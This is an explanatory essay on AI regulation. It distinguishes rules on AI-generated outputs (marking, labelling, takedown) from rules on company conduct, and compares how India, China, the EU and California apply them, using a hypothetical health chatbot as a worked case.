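# Regulating AI outputs versus regulating AI deployment conduct

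## Two things the law can regulate: what AI produces and what companies do

AI regulation, the body of law that governs how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence systems, has grown fast. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The press calls them all "AI legislation", though they deal with subjects as different as deepfakes (realistic forged images, audio or video), biased decision-making software and AI systems that escape human control.

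Most of these laws set either output rules or conduct rules. An *output rule* is a legal duty triggered by a piece of AI-generated content, such as a duty to mark, label or remove it. A *conduct rule* governs how a company designs, tests, offers or uses an AI system, whether or not any single output is unlawful.

Output rules mostly require marking, labels or takedown. *Marking* means adding a machine-readable signal that content is AI-generated, such as a watermark hidden in an image or metadata stored in its file. A *label* gives the same information in a form people can see or hear. *Takedown* means removing content after a complaint or an official order, usually by a deadline.

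Conduct rules vary more than output rules. A company may have to test a system before launch, keep records of its performance, or put a qualified person in charge of the system's decisions. It may have to undergo an *audit*, a structured check by the company or an outsider of whether a system or company meets a stated standard. Ordinary consumer protection law also regulates conduct when it bars a company from misleading customers about an AI product.

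An opinion article in the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald says that the European Union regulates the machine, while India regulates "the mess it leaves behind". That roughly describes each government's emphasis, but the EU also regulates outputs. According to the European Commission, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated content and disclose deepfakes since 2 August 2026.

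### Who owes the duty

The standard names for the parties come from the AI Act, which EU legislators amended in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, has the current definitions. A *provider* is the company that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as an employer screening applicants. People who use AI in a "personal non-professional activity" are not deployers.

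A *platform* is a service that hosts or distributes what users post. Indian law calls platforms intermediaries, a broad term that also covers telecom operators, search engines and online payment sites, according to the law firm Freshfields. Many countries give platforms a *safe harbour*, which protects them from liability for users' posts as long as they meet set conditions.

Curl and Rozenshtein describe a longer chain of seven actors: chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, enabling platforms (social networks, online shops and gig-work sites) and end users. They use "deployer" for a company such as Character.AI, which turns a model into a chatbot for the public. Under the EU's AI Act, that company is a provider, and the deployer is the clinic or bank that uses a finished product.

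### Four questions that separate the two kinds of rule

To classify a rule, it helps to establish what triggers the duty, who bears it, when it applies and what evidence proves a breach.

Most rules can be classified by what triggers the duty. An output rule imposes a duty only once a piece of content exists. A conduct rule imposes one because the company offers or uses the system, even if every answer the system gives is harmless. Article 50 contains both kinds. Its duty to mark content is an output rule, while its duty to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI is a conduct rule, because it applies to the interaction whatever the AI writes.

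Knowing who bears a duty is less helpful for telling output rules from conduct rules. Takedown duties fall on platforms, which usually did not make the content. But providers have marking duties and deployers have some labelling duties, and most conduct rules also apply to these companies.

An output duty starts afresh with each item, while a conduct duty usually runs for as long as the company offers or uses the system. Either kind of rule can apply before or after harm occurs. Curl and Rozenshtein, who separate measures that prevent harm from measures that respond to it, count both takedown, an output rule, and incident reporting, a conduct rule that requires a company to tell a regulator when its system fails badly, as responses. Marking is also an output rule, but it takes effect as the system generates the content, before anyone has seen it.

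Evidence matters most to a regulator with a small staff. An inspector can prove a breach of an output rule with the item and perhaps a time stamp, but usually needs to see inside the company to prove a breach of a conduct rule. Curl and Rozenshtein note that some conduct is easy to check, such as whether a developer submitted a model for review before release. It is much harder to establish whether a company's internal safety practices match its public promises, and enforcement there depends on whistleblowers, audits and investigations. They also cite deterrence research showing that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity. That favours rules whose breach an outsider can see, provided the regulator can also reach the person responsible, which it often cannot do when that person is an anonymous uploader abroad.

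### One false medical claim under both kinds of rule

Suppose a software company sells a health chatbot under its own brand, and a pharmacy chain puts it on its website. A customer asks whether she can stop taking her blood-pressure tablets now that her readings are normal. The chatbot says yes, which is wrong, since the readings may be normal only because of the tablets. She copies the answer into a post on a social network, and several thousand people read it. The software company is the provider, the pharmacy chain is the deployer and the social network is the platform. (Had the pharmacy chain put the chatbot into service under its own brand, the AI Act would treat the chain as a provider.)

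Among the output rules, the European Commission's guidance explains that the EU's marking duty covers text as well as images, audio and video. The software company would therefore have to make the answer detectable as machine-made. The duty applies because the answer is machine-made, whether it is right or wrong, so marking it would satisfy the rule even though the advice is bad.

The AI Act's labelling duty does not cover the post. Under Article 50(4), as set out by the European Commission, the duty for text applies to deployers that publish AI-written material to inform the public. The customer is not a deployer because they are posting privately.

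Under India's rules, the inspector would go to the platform. Since February 2026, platforms there have had three hours to remove unlawful content once someone flags it, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. The accompanying provisions on synthetic content apply to audio and visual material, according to the legal news site LatestLaws, so they don't cover a plain text post. The takedown deadline could still apply, but only to an unlawful post, and a customer's honest mistake about tablets may well break no law. If the post is unlawful, the inspector can easily prove a missed deadline by comparing the time of the notice with the time of removal.

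A conduct rule might instead require companies that offer health chatbots to test them on common medical questions, correct the faults they learn of and warn users to consult a doctor. The post and the platform would then be irrelevant to the case. It would depend on what the software company and the pharmacy chain did before the customer typed her question and after they heard about the answer. The false answer would be a reason to investigate but would prove little alone, because even a careful company's chatbot will sometimes be wrong. A correct answer would not prove that a company had been careful, either. The inspector would need test results, complaint logs and a record of changes to the system.

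That evidence is harder to judge for a chatbot than for older kinds of AI. In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) point out that policymakers developed audits and impact assessments with predictive AI in mind, meaning systems trained for a single task such as scoring loan applicants. An evaluator can set aside past cases with known outcomes and count how many such a system gets right. A generative system has no single task to measure, and its behaviour changes with the wording of a request and with adjustments that later companies make. Wang, Selbst and colleagues conclude that regulation should target uses and impacts instead of the technical properties of models. That advice is fairly easy to follow for the pharmacy's chatbot, since doctors could write a few thousand questions with agreed answers. It is much harder to follow for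 a general-purpose chatbot that people also happen to consult about their medicines.

The two kinds of rule also protect different people. A takedown protects people who have not yet read the post, but not the other customers who asked the chatbot the same question, got the same wrong answer and told nobody. A conduct rule can protect those customers, but it does not remove the post.

Curl and Rozenshtein use a very similar case to explain the "least-cost avoider", the liability-law principle that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious about medical claims, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform could have labelled or filtered the content, and the user could have checked it. They accept that reasonable people will disagree about which of these would have been cheapest. They lean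 towards holding developers and deployers responsible for unpredictable system failures, and users responsible for deliberate misuse.

### Mixed rules and the safeguard duty

Some rules regulate both what AI produces and what companies do, because for certain harms either approach alone works badly. Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI systems from producing sexual images of real people without their consent. If it punished the provider for every such image, even a provider with excellent filters would break the law whenever one user got past them. If it required only that providers assess the risk and write down their policies, a provider could comply while its system continued to produce the images.

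A *safeguard duty* is a mixed rule that names a harmful output and requires adequate protections against producing it. The clearest example is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and applies the duty from 2 December 2026. It bans placing on the market AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. If a system has some other purpose, the ban applies only if the prohibited output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

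Applying the four questions here gives mixed results. The duty names a type of content, as an output rule does, but it binds the provider from the moment the system goes on sale. An inspector needs evidence about both outputs and conduct, showing that the system can produce the material repeatedly and that the protections fall short. The regulation's preamble lists refusal training, filters and abuse detection among the possible measures, and treats them as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider is therefore not automatically in breach because one image slips through, or automatically protected by having a well-written policy. This standard creates uncertainty because providers and regulators can disagree about what the state of the art is, and it will change as the technology does.

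Safe harbours can also combine rules on outputs with rules on conduct. India's amendments extended platforms' general due-diligence obligations to AI-generated content, the legal news site Bar and Bench (2026) reports. An Indian platform must therefore meet ongoing obligations about how it runs its service and also remove particular posts.

### Which harms, and how thinly spread

Curl and Rozenshtein sort the harms of AI into six categories: misinformation, bias in automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. Output rules fit misinformation most naturally, because the content itself causes the harm. They fit bias less well, because a single rejection letter looks lawful and the discrimination shows only when someone compares thousands of decisions. Colorado's legislature responded in 2024 with a conduct rule requiring developers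 of high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination, but lawmakers later postponed it.

Psychological harm can be just as hard to find in a single output. A *companion service* is an AI service built for ongoing emotional interaction with a user. Months of conversation with one may leave someone isolated, even if no single message looks objectionable.

To address security threats, lawmakers focus on *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The AI Act has a similar category, models whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced ones. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. These are conduct rules, and they apply before anyone has misused a model.

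Harms in all six categories also differ in how widely they are spread. A *diffuse harm* is small or hard to prove for each person but large across a population. One example is the slow loss of trust in all video, which leaves every viewer a little less able to learn from what they see, with no particular file to blame. By contrast, a forged video of a named politician taking a bribe seriously injures one person, who can point to the file and demand its removal. Curl and Rozenshtein note that forgeries also create a "liar's dividend", because once people expect them, it is easier to dismiss authentic footage as fake. They observe that lawsuits suit diffuse harms poorly because each person's loss is too small to be worth a case, and some of these harms have no single defendant to sue.

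The four jurisdictions give different weight to the two kinds of rule. California represents the US states in the table because they have no common AI statute.

| Jurisdiction | Main output rule | Main conduct rule |
|---|---|---|
| India | Amended IT Rules on synthetic content, in force 20 February 2026 | No binding AI-specific rule; voluntary guidelines, November 2025 |
| European Union | AI Act, Article 50, from 2 August 2026 | AI Act duties for high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
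| China | Labelling measures for AI-generated content, in force 1 September 2025 | Interim measures for generative AI services, in force 15 August 2023 |
| US states (California) | AI Transparency Act, operative 2 August 2026 | Frontier AI law (SB 53), signed September 2025 |

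## The case for removing and labelling unlawful content: India

India has no general AI statute. Its government relies mostly on older laws, and in February 2026 it extended the rules for online platforms to cover realistic synthetic images, audio and video. Defenders of this approach think content is the most practical thing for a government to regulate.

### Why regulate the content

Someone who finds a forged video of herself can show it to a platform, a police officer or a court without knowing which model made it or how the developer tested it. This matters because anyone can download some image and voice models and run them at home, where no company operates the system and a regulator has none to inspect. The platform carrying the video is much easier to find, and a platform with millions of Indian users has a business in India to protect.

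Existing law also settles much of the argument about what to forbid. A legislature that writes conduct rules has to decide which uses of AI are risky and how much care is enough, often before it has seen many of the harms. India's Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act) already makes it a crime to steal someone's identity, to cheat by impersonating someone through a computer, or to publish private images of a person. A fraudster who clones a voice breaks the same law as one who imitates it over the phone. *IT Act & Rules*, a set of answers from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), lists prison terms of up to three years for each of these three offences, and up to seven for publishing child sexual abuse material.

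Removal can also be fast. *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026), an article in the newspaper The Pioneer, reports that Indian officials say the old 36-hour deadline was too slow once content had gone viral. An audit might show months later that a company had tested its model badly, but an unlawful video made with the model would have stayed online in the meantime.

Finally, developers can build and launch AI systems without filing anything or seeking approval, which appeals to a government that wants a domestic AI industry.

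All four arguments depend on there being an item of content that somebody can find and that a law forbids, and biased decisions rarely involve one.

### From permission to existing law

The Indian government briefly tried the opposite approach. On 1 March 2024 MeitY sent platforms an advisory telling them to get its explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory followed a public row over an answer that Google's Gemini chatbot gave about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Start-up founders and investors objected, and lawyers questioned whether the ministry had any power to license models through an advisory.

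On 15 March, within two weeks of issuing the advisory, the ministry replaced it with one that dropped the permission requirement, a demanding rule on conduct, and kept mainly the requests about outputs. The new advisory still asked platforms to warn users that untested models might be unreliable, and to attach labels or metadata to synthetic content that people could use as deepfakes or misinformation.

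MeitY set out the reasoning more fully in its non-binding *India AI Governance Guidelines*, published in November 2025. The guidelines conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime can handle many of the risks. They recommend targeted amendments where those laws fall short, voluntary commitments by companies, and a national database of AI incidents.

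The IT Act defines an intermediary as a service that handles electronic records on behalf of other people. That definition fits a social network well, but it is less clear whether it covers a system that writes or draws the content itself.

The ministry was already drafting one such amendment. On 22 October 2025 it published draft rules on synthetic content, and it notified the final rules on 10 February 2026. Hogan Lovells noted that platforms had ten days to comply.

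### What counts as synthetic

The amended rules apply to "synthetically generated information". According to Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a page on a government information portal, this means audio or visual content, or both, that someone has created or altered "artificially or algorithmically" using a computer. The content must also appear real and depict a person or event in a way that viewers would probably take for real.

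The definition covers cloned voices and realistic images of people at events that never happened, but not obvious cartoons. Because it does not mention AI, it should also cover convincing forgeries made by hand in ordinary editing software.

The pharmacy chatbot's written answer therefore needs no label, and India has no consumer safety regime for AI that would cover it instead. The law firm JSA notes in *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026) that text may be an exception if it creates a false document or electronic record.

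The final rules also exclude three kinds of ordinary work:

- routine, good-faith editing, such as colour correction, noise reduction or compression, that does not change the meaning of the material;
- good-faith preparation of documents, training materials, research outputs and illustrative content, as long as it produces no false record;
- changes made only to improve accessibility, clarity, translation or searchability.

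The October draft had none of these exclusions and was not limited to audio and visual material. In *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, a post on the Indian intellectual property blog SpicyIP, Nanda (2026) calls the draft "extraordinarily overbroad" and welcomes the exclusions. Nanda still objects that the definition covers any realistic depiction, whether or not it could hurt anyone.

### Content to block and content to label

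The rules divide synthetic content into material that intermediaries must block and material that they must label. The duty falls on any intermediary whose service lets people create or share synthetic content. It must use "reasonable and appropriate" technical measures to stop users from making or sharing synthetic content that breaks any law. The rules name four categories in particular:

- child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and other obscene or privacy-invading content;
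- false documents and electronic records;
- content relating to the making or procurement of explosives, arms or ammunition;
- depictions of a person or event that misrepresent what someone said or did, or what happened, in a way that is "likely to deceive".

This is a safeguard duty, so India regulates some conduct even without a general law on AI companies.

All other synthetic content needs an easily noticeable label or, if it is audio, a spoken notice at the start. As far as technically feasible, it must also carry permanent metadata, including a unique identifier for the service that created or altered it. Intermediaries must not help users remove any of these. MeitY's examples of such help are a "remove watermark" option and an option to export a file without its metadata.

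The rules require a label to be prominent but set no minimum size or duration. The October draft would have required it to cover 10% of the picture or of the audio's running time, and some accounts still give that figure. JSA, Nanda and WITNESS, a human-rights group that works with people who film abuses, all confirm that the ministry replaced it with the general standard of prominence. A small label can now comply if viewers will notice it, which gives designers more freedom and leaves inspectors with a less precise test.

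The relationship between the two groups of content is less clear. Suppose a comedian posts a realistic fake speech by a politician with a large "AI-generated" banner. The banner might make the video unlikely to deceive, in which case the platform would be allowed to carry it. But the rules do not state that a label has this effect, so a cautious platform may block the video.

Before publishing an upload, platforms with more than 5 million registered users in India must also ask the user to declare whether it is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the item if the user declares it synthetic or the check indicates that it is. MeitY envisions a yes-or-no question on the upload page, followed by a check of the file's metadata and other detection signals.

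### Deadlines and the loss of safe harbour

The ministry also shortened every main deadline for dealing with complaints and orders. These deadlines apply to unlawful content whether or not a machine made it. The figures below come from MeitY.

| What starts the clock | Old deadline | Deadline since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
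| A complaint about nudity, sexual content, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain complaints seeking removal of other content that the rules prohibit | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Other user complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

An ordinary user cannot trigger the three-hour deadline, so it is narrower than many summaries suggest. A user's complaint about the blood-pressure post would start one of the longer deadlines, but a platform that receives a valid notice from an official has three hours to comply. Officials can send these notices through Sahyog, a central government portal. The German broadcaster DW reports that the notices can target content that is illegal under any Indian law, including laws on national security and public order.

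Deadlines this short give platforms a reason to delete content before assessing it, and free-speech groups object strongly to them. Removals have grown. Surya and Usmani, in *Blocked, never told why*, report that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, compared with 28,000 in the same months of 2025, though those figures cover all kinds of content.

The main sanction for ignoring the rules is the loss of safe harbour under Section 79 of the IT Act. Losing it exposes the platform to liability for users' posts rather than to an automatic fine, and anyone who sues or prosecutes must still prove that the post broke some other law. The threat is serious for a sexual deepfake but much weaker for a harmless AI video of a street parade that merely lacks its label, since nobody has a legal claim over that video.

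The threat is greater if a platform loses its protection altogether and not just for one item. The government argued for this broader reading in 2021, when it told the Delhi High Court that Twitter had lost its immunity by failing to appoint the local officers the rules required. The February rules add that a large platform counts as having failed in its due diligence if it "knowingly" permits or promotes synthetic content in breach of the rules, or fails to act on it.

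Nanda sees a legal problem under Section 79, which protects services that are fairly passive. One of its conditions is that the intermediary does not select or modify the information it transmits, and a platform that screens every upload and adds labels looks much more like an editor. The February rules provide that a platform does not lose its safe harbour by removing content in compliance with them, but Nanda doubts that a ministry's rules can override the Act under which it made them, a question for the courts to decide.

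### What has changed since February

These rules came into force on 20 February 2026 through official notification G.S.R. 120(E), but some newspapers mistakenly described them as a proposal that August. The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) reported that MeitY had released draft amendments for consultation, and Singh's article also treats the shorter deadlines as suggestions. The August stories followed a statement to the lower house of parliament in which a junior minister, Jitin Prasada, described duties that already applied, as IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI-generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) shows.

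Since February, the government has suggested further changes to the rules. Changes suggested by April would require intermediaries to follow the ministry's administrative orders to keep their immunity, according to Amnesty International's *India proposed changes to digital media regulation would facilitate abusive powers* (2026). Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) reported that in early November the government was considering whether to make platforms liable for content that their algorithms promote and to let users seek faster removal of deepfakes.

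In the November advisory, the government asked streaming services and news sites to take greater care in nine areas, including the time-stamping of visuals and the use of AI-generated content, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026). The Information and Broadcasting Ministry had sent private television channels a similar letter in October, advising them to use AI tools only in an assisting role. Neither document amends the IT Rules. As with its March 2024 advisories, the government told companies what it expected without creating a new legal duty.

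### The objection to the labelling rules

WITNESS's *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* makes the most detailed case against the labelling half of the scheme. A platform can label synthetic content only if it knows which uploads are synthetic. Honest users will declare theirs, but fraudsters will not, so the platform has to rely on detection software to find those. WITNESS tested such software with its own benchmark and found that results varied with the type of file and the setting, with many errors in both directions, so a good deepfake may pass while genuine footage of police violence may be marked as fake. WITNESS asked the ministry to drop the verification duty in its November 2025 comments on the draft, but the ministry kept it.

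WITNESS would rather rely on provenance, a record of how a file was made that travels with it. India's rules require metadata but not an open standard such as Content Credentials, which uses cryptographic signatures to expose tampering. Each company can therefore invent its own system, which other platforms may be unable to read. The Indian identifier also shows only which service handled the file, so a journalist who used AI to add subtitles and a forger who invented the whole scene could end up with the same kind of mark.

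WITNESS also argues that the duty falls on the wrong companies. The wording might be broad enough to cover AI developers, but because the rules regulate intermediaries, WITNESS expects platforms to bear the duty in practice. Platforms would then have to guess whether a file was AI-generated, which the developer could have recorded with certainty when its system made the file.

The best reply is that provenance is itself weak. Even Tech Policy Press' *India bets on AI detection. Every regulator should watch what happens next*, which largely shares WITNESS's view, accepts that people can strip or fake metadata. Someone planning a fraud will remove the record or choose a tool that never writes one. The files that matter most will therefore often arrive with no reliable history, so someone has to examine the files themselves, and the platform is the last party able to do so before strangers see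 them. The rules require only reasonable measures from the platform and deem a large platform at fault when it knowingly fails to act, so it should not lose safe harbour over an honest detection error.

Defenders can also point out that the rules cover more than social networks. The ban on exporting files without metadata makes little sense unless it applies to the tools that create them, and Hogan Lovells reads the duty as covering intermediaries that offer such tools. This is a fair answer to WITNESS on the text of the rules, but a weaker one on enforcement because of the gap identified in the 2025 guidelines. If a court decided that an image generator was not an intermediary, its operator would have no safe harbour to lose, so the main sanction would not apply. The operator might still be directly liable for an unlawful image, but probably not for a missing label.

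Defenders of India's rules have no good answer to the criticism that the rules don't require open standards. The case for regulating outputs doesn't depend on each company using its own format. California requires provenance data to follow widely accepted industry specifications, without naming a technology, and India could amend its rules to do the same.

WITNESS objected that users get no notice when a platform blocks or removes their content, and no way to challenge the decision. This complaint about due process has lost a little of its force since February. The government points to the grievance officers whom platforms must appoint and to a central appeal forum that users can reach online. An appeal is little use to users who do not know what happened, but in October 2026 a High Court held that they must receive a copy of the government's notice, as LiveLaw's *Social Media Users Must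 Be Given Copy Of Govt Intimation To Intermediary* (2026) reports. On 2 December the Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported that MeitY had advised platforms to share such notices with the people affected. The advice does not cover separate blocking orders under Section 69A of the IT Act. It also concerns only government notices, so it would not help a user whose genuine video a platform's own software had wrongly marked as synthetic.

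WITNESS's criticism of detection weakens the case for the takedown rules much less than the case for the labelling rules. A platform that receives a court order against a fraudulent video can remove it without knowing whether AI was involved. WITNESS supports fast removal of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, because each new view adds to the harm. It objects to applying the same three-hour deadline to a defamation complaint, and it thinks removal comes too late to be the main defence even for intimate images. For labelling, it wants developers to attach the signal when their systems create the content, so that platforms can rely on something better than a detector.

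## The case for marking AI content at its source: China and the European Union

China, the European Union and California already have the kind of law WITNESS wanted from India. In each, the company whose system produces a synthetic picture, voice or video must mark it before the user receives it. The three laws differ on whether people must be able to see the mark and on what platforms must do with it.

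### Why mark at the source

WITNESS argued that a platform can only guess at the origin of an unmarked picture. The company that generated the picture can record its origin automatically, and every platform, newsroom and court that later handles the file can use that record. On the question of origin, then, the provider is what Curl and Rozenshtein call the least-cost avoider, even when someone else could have prevented the harm more easily.

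An inspector can also check compliance without waiting for a complaint, by opening an account with an image generator, asking for a picture and examining the file. The company at fault is usually easier to find than an anonymous uploader.

Marking also avoids the hurried judgements that India's three-hour deadline encourages. A marking rule applies to true and false pictures alike, and a picture marked by mistake stays online. This approach suits diffuse harms such as misinformation at scale. The European Commission lists that harm among its reasons for the transparency duties, along with fraud, impersonation and consumer deception.

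Supporters have to concede that a determined forger can avoid the mark, as defenders of India's rules point out. A missing mark therefore doesn't show whether a file is authentic. But supporters can still argue that if the mainstream generators mark their output, platforms can label much of the synthetic content they carry without guessing, and need detection software only for the rest.

### How the marking techniques work

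*Metadata* is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound, such as the date a camera records with a photograph. An AI generator can write its own name, the time and a unique number there. Anyone can edit plain metadata, so stronger systems add a digital signature. The provider's software computes a short code from the contents of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed the content or its metadata.

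Content Credentials, the open standard that India's rules leave out, works this way. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that the signatures do not stop people from deleting the metadata altogether. A screenshot also lacks the metadata, because it is a new file.

A *watermark* is part of the content itself. The generator shifts pixel values or sound samples by amounts too small to notice, in a pattern that software can detect later. The pattern can survive a screenshot, although cropping, compression or a deliberate attack may weaken it.

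A text watermark has to work through the choice of words. In one common method, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves, differently at each step, and the model slightly favours words from one half. Someone with the key can count how many words come from the favoured halves. Suppose the watermark raises that share from 50% to 60%. A passage of 200 tokens (words and word fragments) would then contain about 120 favoured tokens instead of 100, and unmarked text would reach 120 by chance only about three times in a thousand. A passage of 50 tokens would contain about 30 instead of 25, which unmarked text reaches about one time in ten. This kind of watermark is therefore unreliable in short answers.

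*Logs* and *fingerprints* stay with the provider. A log is a stored record of what the system produced. A fingerprint is a compact summary of a picture or recording that stays similar after resizing or compression. To check a file, the provider compares it with its stored logs or fingerprints. Nobody can strip these records from the file because they were never in it, but the provider must keep a database of what its customers made, which reduces their privacy. The law firm PLMJ notes that fingerprinting suits audio and images better, while logging suits text, and that neither alone satisfies EU law.

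In these laws, a *detector* is the tool that reads the metadata, looks for the watermark or queries the log. It can establish that a particular company's system made a file. A negative result means only that it found no mark from that company, so a journalist with a suspicious video might have to try one detector after another. WITNESS tested a different kind of tool, forensic software that looks for traces of AI in unmarked files.

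The techniques work best together. In the most durable version of Content Credentials, a watermark or fingerprint links the content to a signed record stored elsewhere, so someone who finds a copy stripped of its metadata can still recover its history.

### China: visible labels, hidden labels and a duty for everyone

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, released labelling rules in March 2025 that took effect on 1 September. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) reports that they implement labelling duties already found in regulations on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis (China's legal term for deepfakes and similar content) and generative AI. The *Labelling Measures*, available in English in the AGORA database of AI laws as *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025),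 assign the duties. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, prescribes the format. Such standards have almost the same authority as law, according to Geopolitechs' translation and commentary, *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*.

The Measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Providers must add a visible label if their service could confuse or mislead the public. The standard's long list of typical cases includes chatbots that write like a person, voice imitation, face swapping, music creation and ordinary text-to-image tools.

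The standard gives designers little discretion. A written label must combine "AI" or "artificial intelligence" with a word for generated or synthesised. On an image, the characters must be at least 5% as tall as the shortest side, so a picture measuring 1,080 by 1,350 pixels needs lettering at least 54 pixels tall. A video must show its label from the opening frame for at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". Chinese inspectors can check a label's size by measuring it, whereas India's ministry dropped its numerical test in favour of "prominent" labels.

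A chatbot can display the notice beside its answers instead of inside them. But if the service lets users download, copy or export content, the resulting file must contain the visible label, so that the notice stays with the content when it leaves the app.

Providers must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata, in a field named "AIGC". The label records whether the content is synthetic, the provider's name or code, and a unique number, with space for the platform that distributes the file. A practice guide from August 2025 explains how to add the label to six families of image format, including JPEG and PNG, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025).

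This hidden label is technically weak. The Measures encourage watermarks, but neither they nor the standard requires them. A provider may use a reserved part of the field to protect the label's integrity, but does not have to. Someone with basic software could therefore delete an unprotected label or add one to a genuine photograph. China relies instead on a ban on maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing labels, or supplying others with tools for doing so.

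#### What platforms do with the labels

Chinese platforms must check the metadata of what users upload and give them a way to declare synthetic content. The notice they add depends on what they find.

| Class | What the platform finds | Notice to viewers | Code in the metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A hidden label identifying the file as synthetic | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| Declared | No hidden label, but the user declares the content synthetic | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
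| Suspected | Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

The platform then adds its own name or code and a reference number to the file's metadata, so the next platform to receive the file can read the earlier finding.

The three classes partly answer WITNESS's complaint about detection errors. An Indian platform must label a file as synthetic whether the user says it is or software only indicates it, while a Chinese platform can mark an uncertain case as "suspected". That class depends on the same kind of imperfect software, and the notice still does some harm to a person whose footage is genuine, but it does not make a false claim.

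App stores must also ask, when they review an app, whether it offers generative AI and, if so, check its labelling materials. Providers must supply similar materials when they register algorithms or undergo safety assessments with regulators. These conduct rules support an output rule by giving officials a chance to catch a missing label before the service has many users.

People who post synthetic content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Unlike the EU's labelling duty, this one applies whether or not they are acting professionally.

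#### Content without a visible label

Some users have good reasons to want an image without a visible label, such as a designer who will combine it with other material. Article 9 of the Measures lets a provider supply one on request, once its service agreement has made clear that the user takes on the duty to label and responsibility for how they use the content. The provider must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

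The exception covers only the visible label, so the hidden one should still be in the file. If the image later causes trouble, investigators can consult the logs. But the Measures do not list what the logs must contain, and the logs may no longer exist if a forgery resurfaces after a year. They also let the authorities trace anyone who asked for unlabelled content, including people with legitimate reasons.

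The Measures set no fines of their own. Article 13 leaves breaches to the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities, which act under other laws.

### The European Union: marks from providers, labels from deployers

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on nearly everything their systems generate. Deployers have to add a label for people, but only to deepfakes and some published text. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) notes that the provider's mark does not fulfill the deployer's duty.

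The provider's methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty applies to general-purpose systems and to single-purpose tools such as voice cloners. It excludes assistance with standard editing, such as spell-checking or minor cropping. Under the Commission's guidelines, it also excludes source code, messages between machines and very short outputs such as image captions.

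For deployers, a deepfake is image, audio or video content that resembles real people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The deployer's intentions do not matter. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the test is whether a reasonable viewer might think that what is shown could be real. A digitally de-aged actor counts, but an invented species does not. Artistic and satirical works still need a disclosure, but in a form that does not spoil the work.

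The duty for text covers AI-written material that informs the public on matters such as politics, health or consumer safety. It does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A cursory sign-off is not enough, and the exception no longer applies if AI substantively edits the text again after the review.

Identifying the deployer can take some care. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* gives the example of a company that commissions an advertisement, which is not a deployer if it has no control over how its agency uses AI. A business can also be both provider and deployer.

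#### The code of practice

Article 50 does not name a technique, so the Commission had independent experts write a voluntary code of practice, which it published on 10 June 2026. Because the experts found that no single technique yet meets all four legal requirements, providers that sign the code must normally use at least two kinds of machine-readable mark.

For images, audio and video, that means signed, time-stamped metadata plus an imperceptible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that the duty for text begins only above 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The pharmacy chatbot's answer about blood-pressure tablets would probably be shorter, so a signatory could leave it without a watermark. Logs and fingerprints are optional.

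Signatories must also offer a detector, in principle free of charge. Regulators, the police, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers get access without volume limits. By 2 February 2027, providers must make their watermark detectors interoperable. They can use a common interface that routes each query to the right detector, a readable "signpost" inside the content, a shared detection service or another equally effective method. This would address WITNESS's concern about incompatible private systems.

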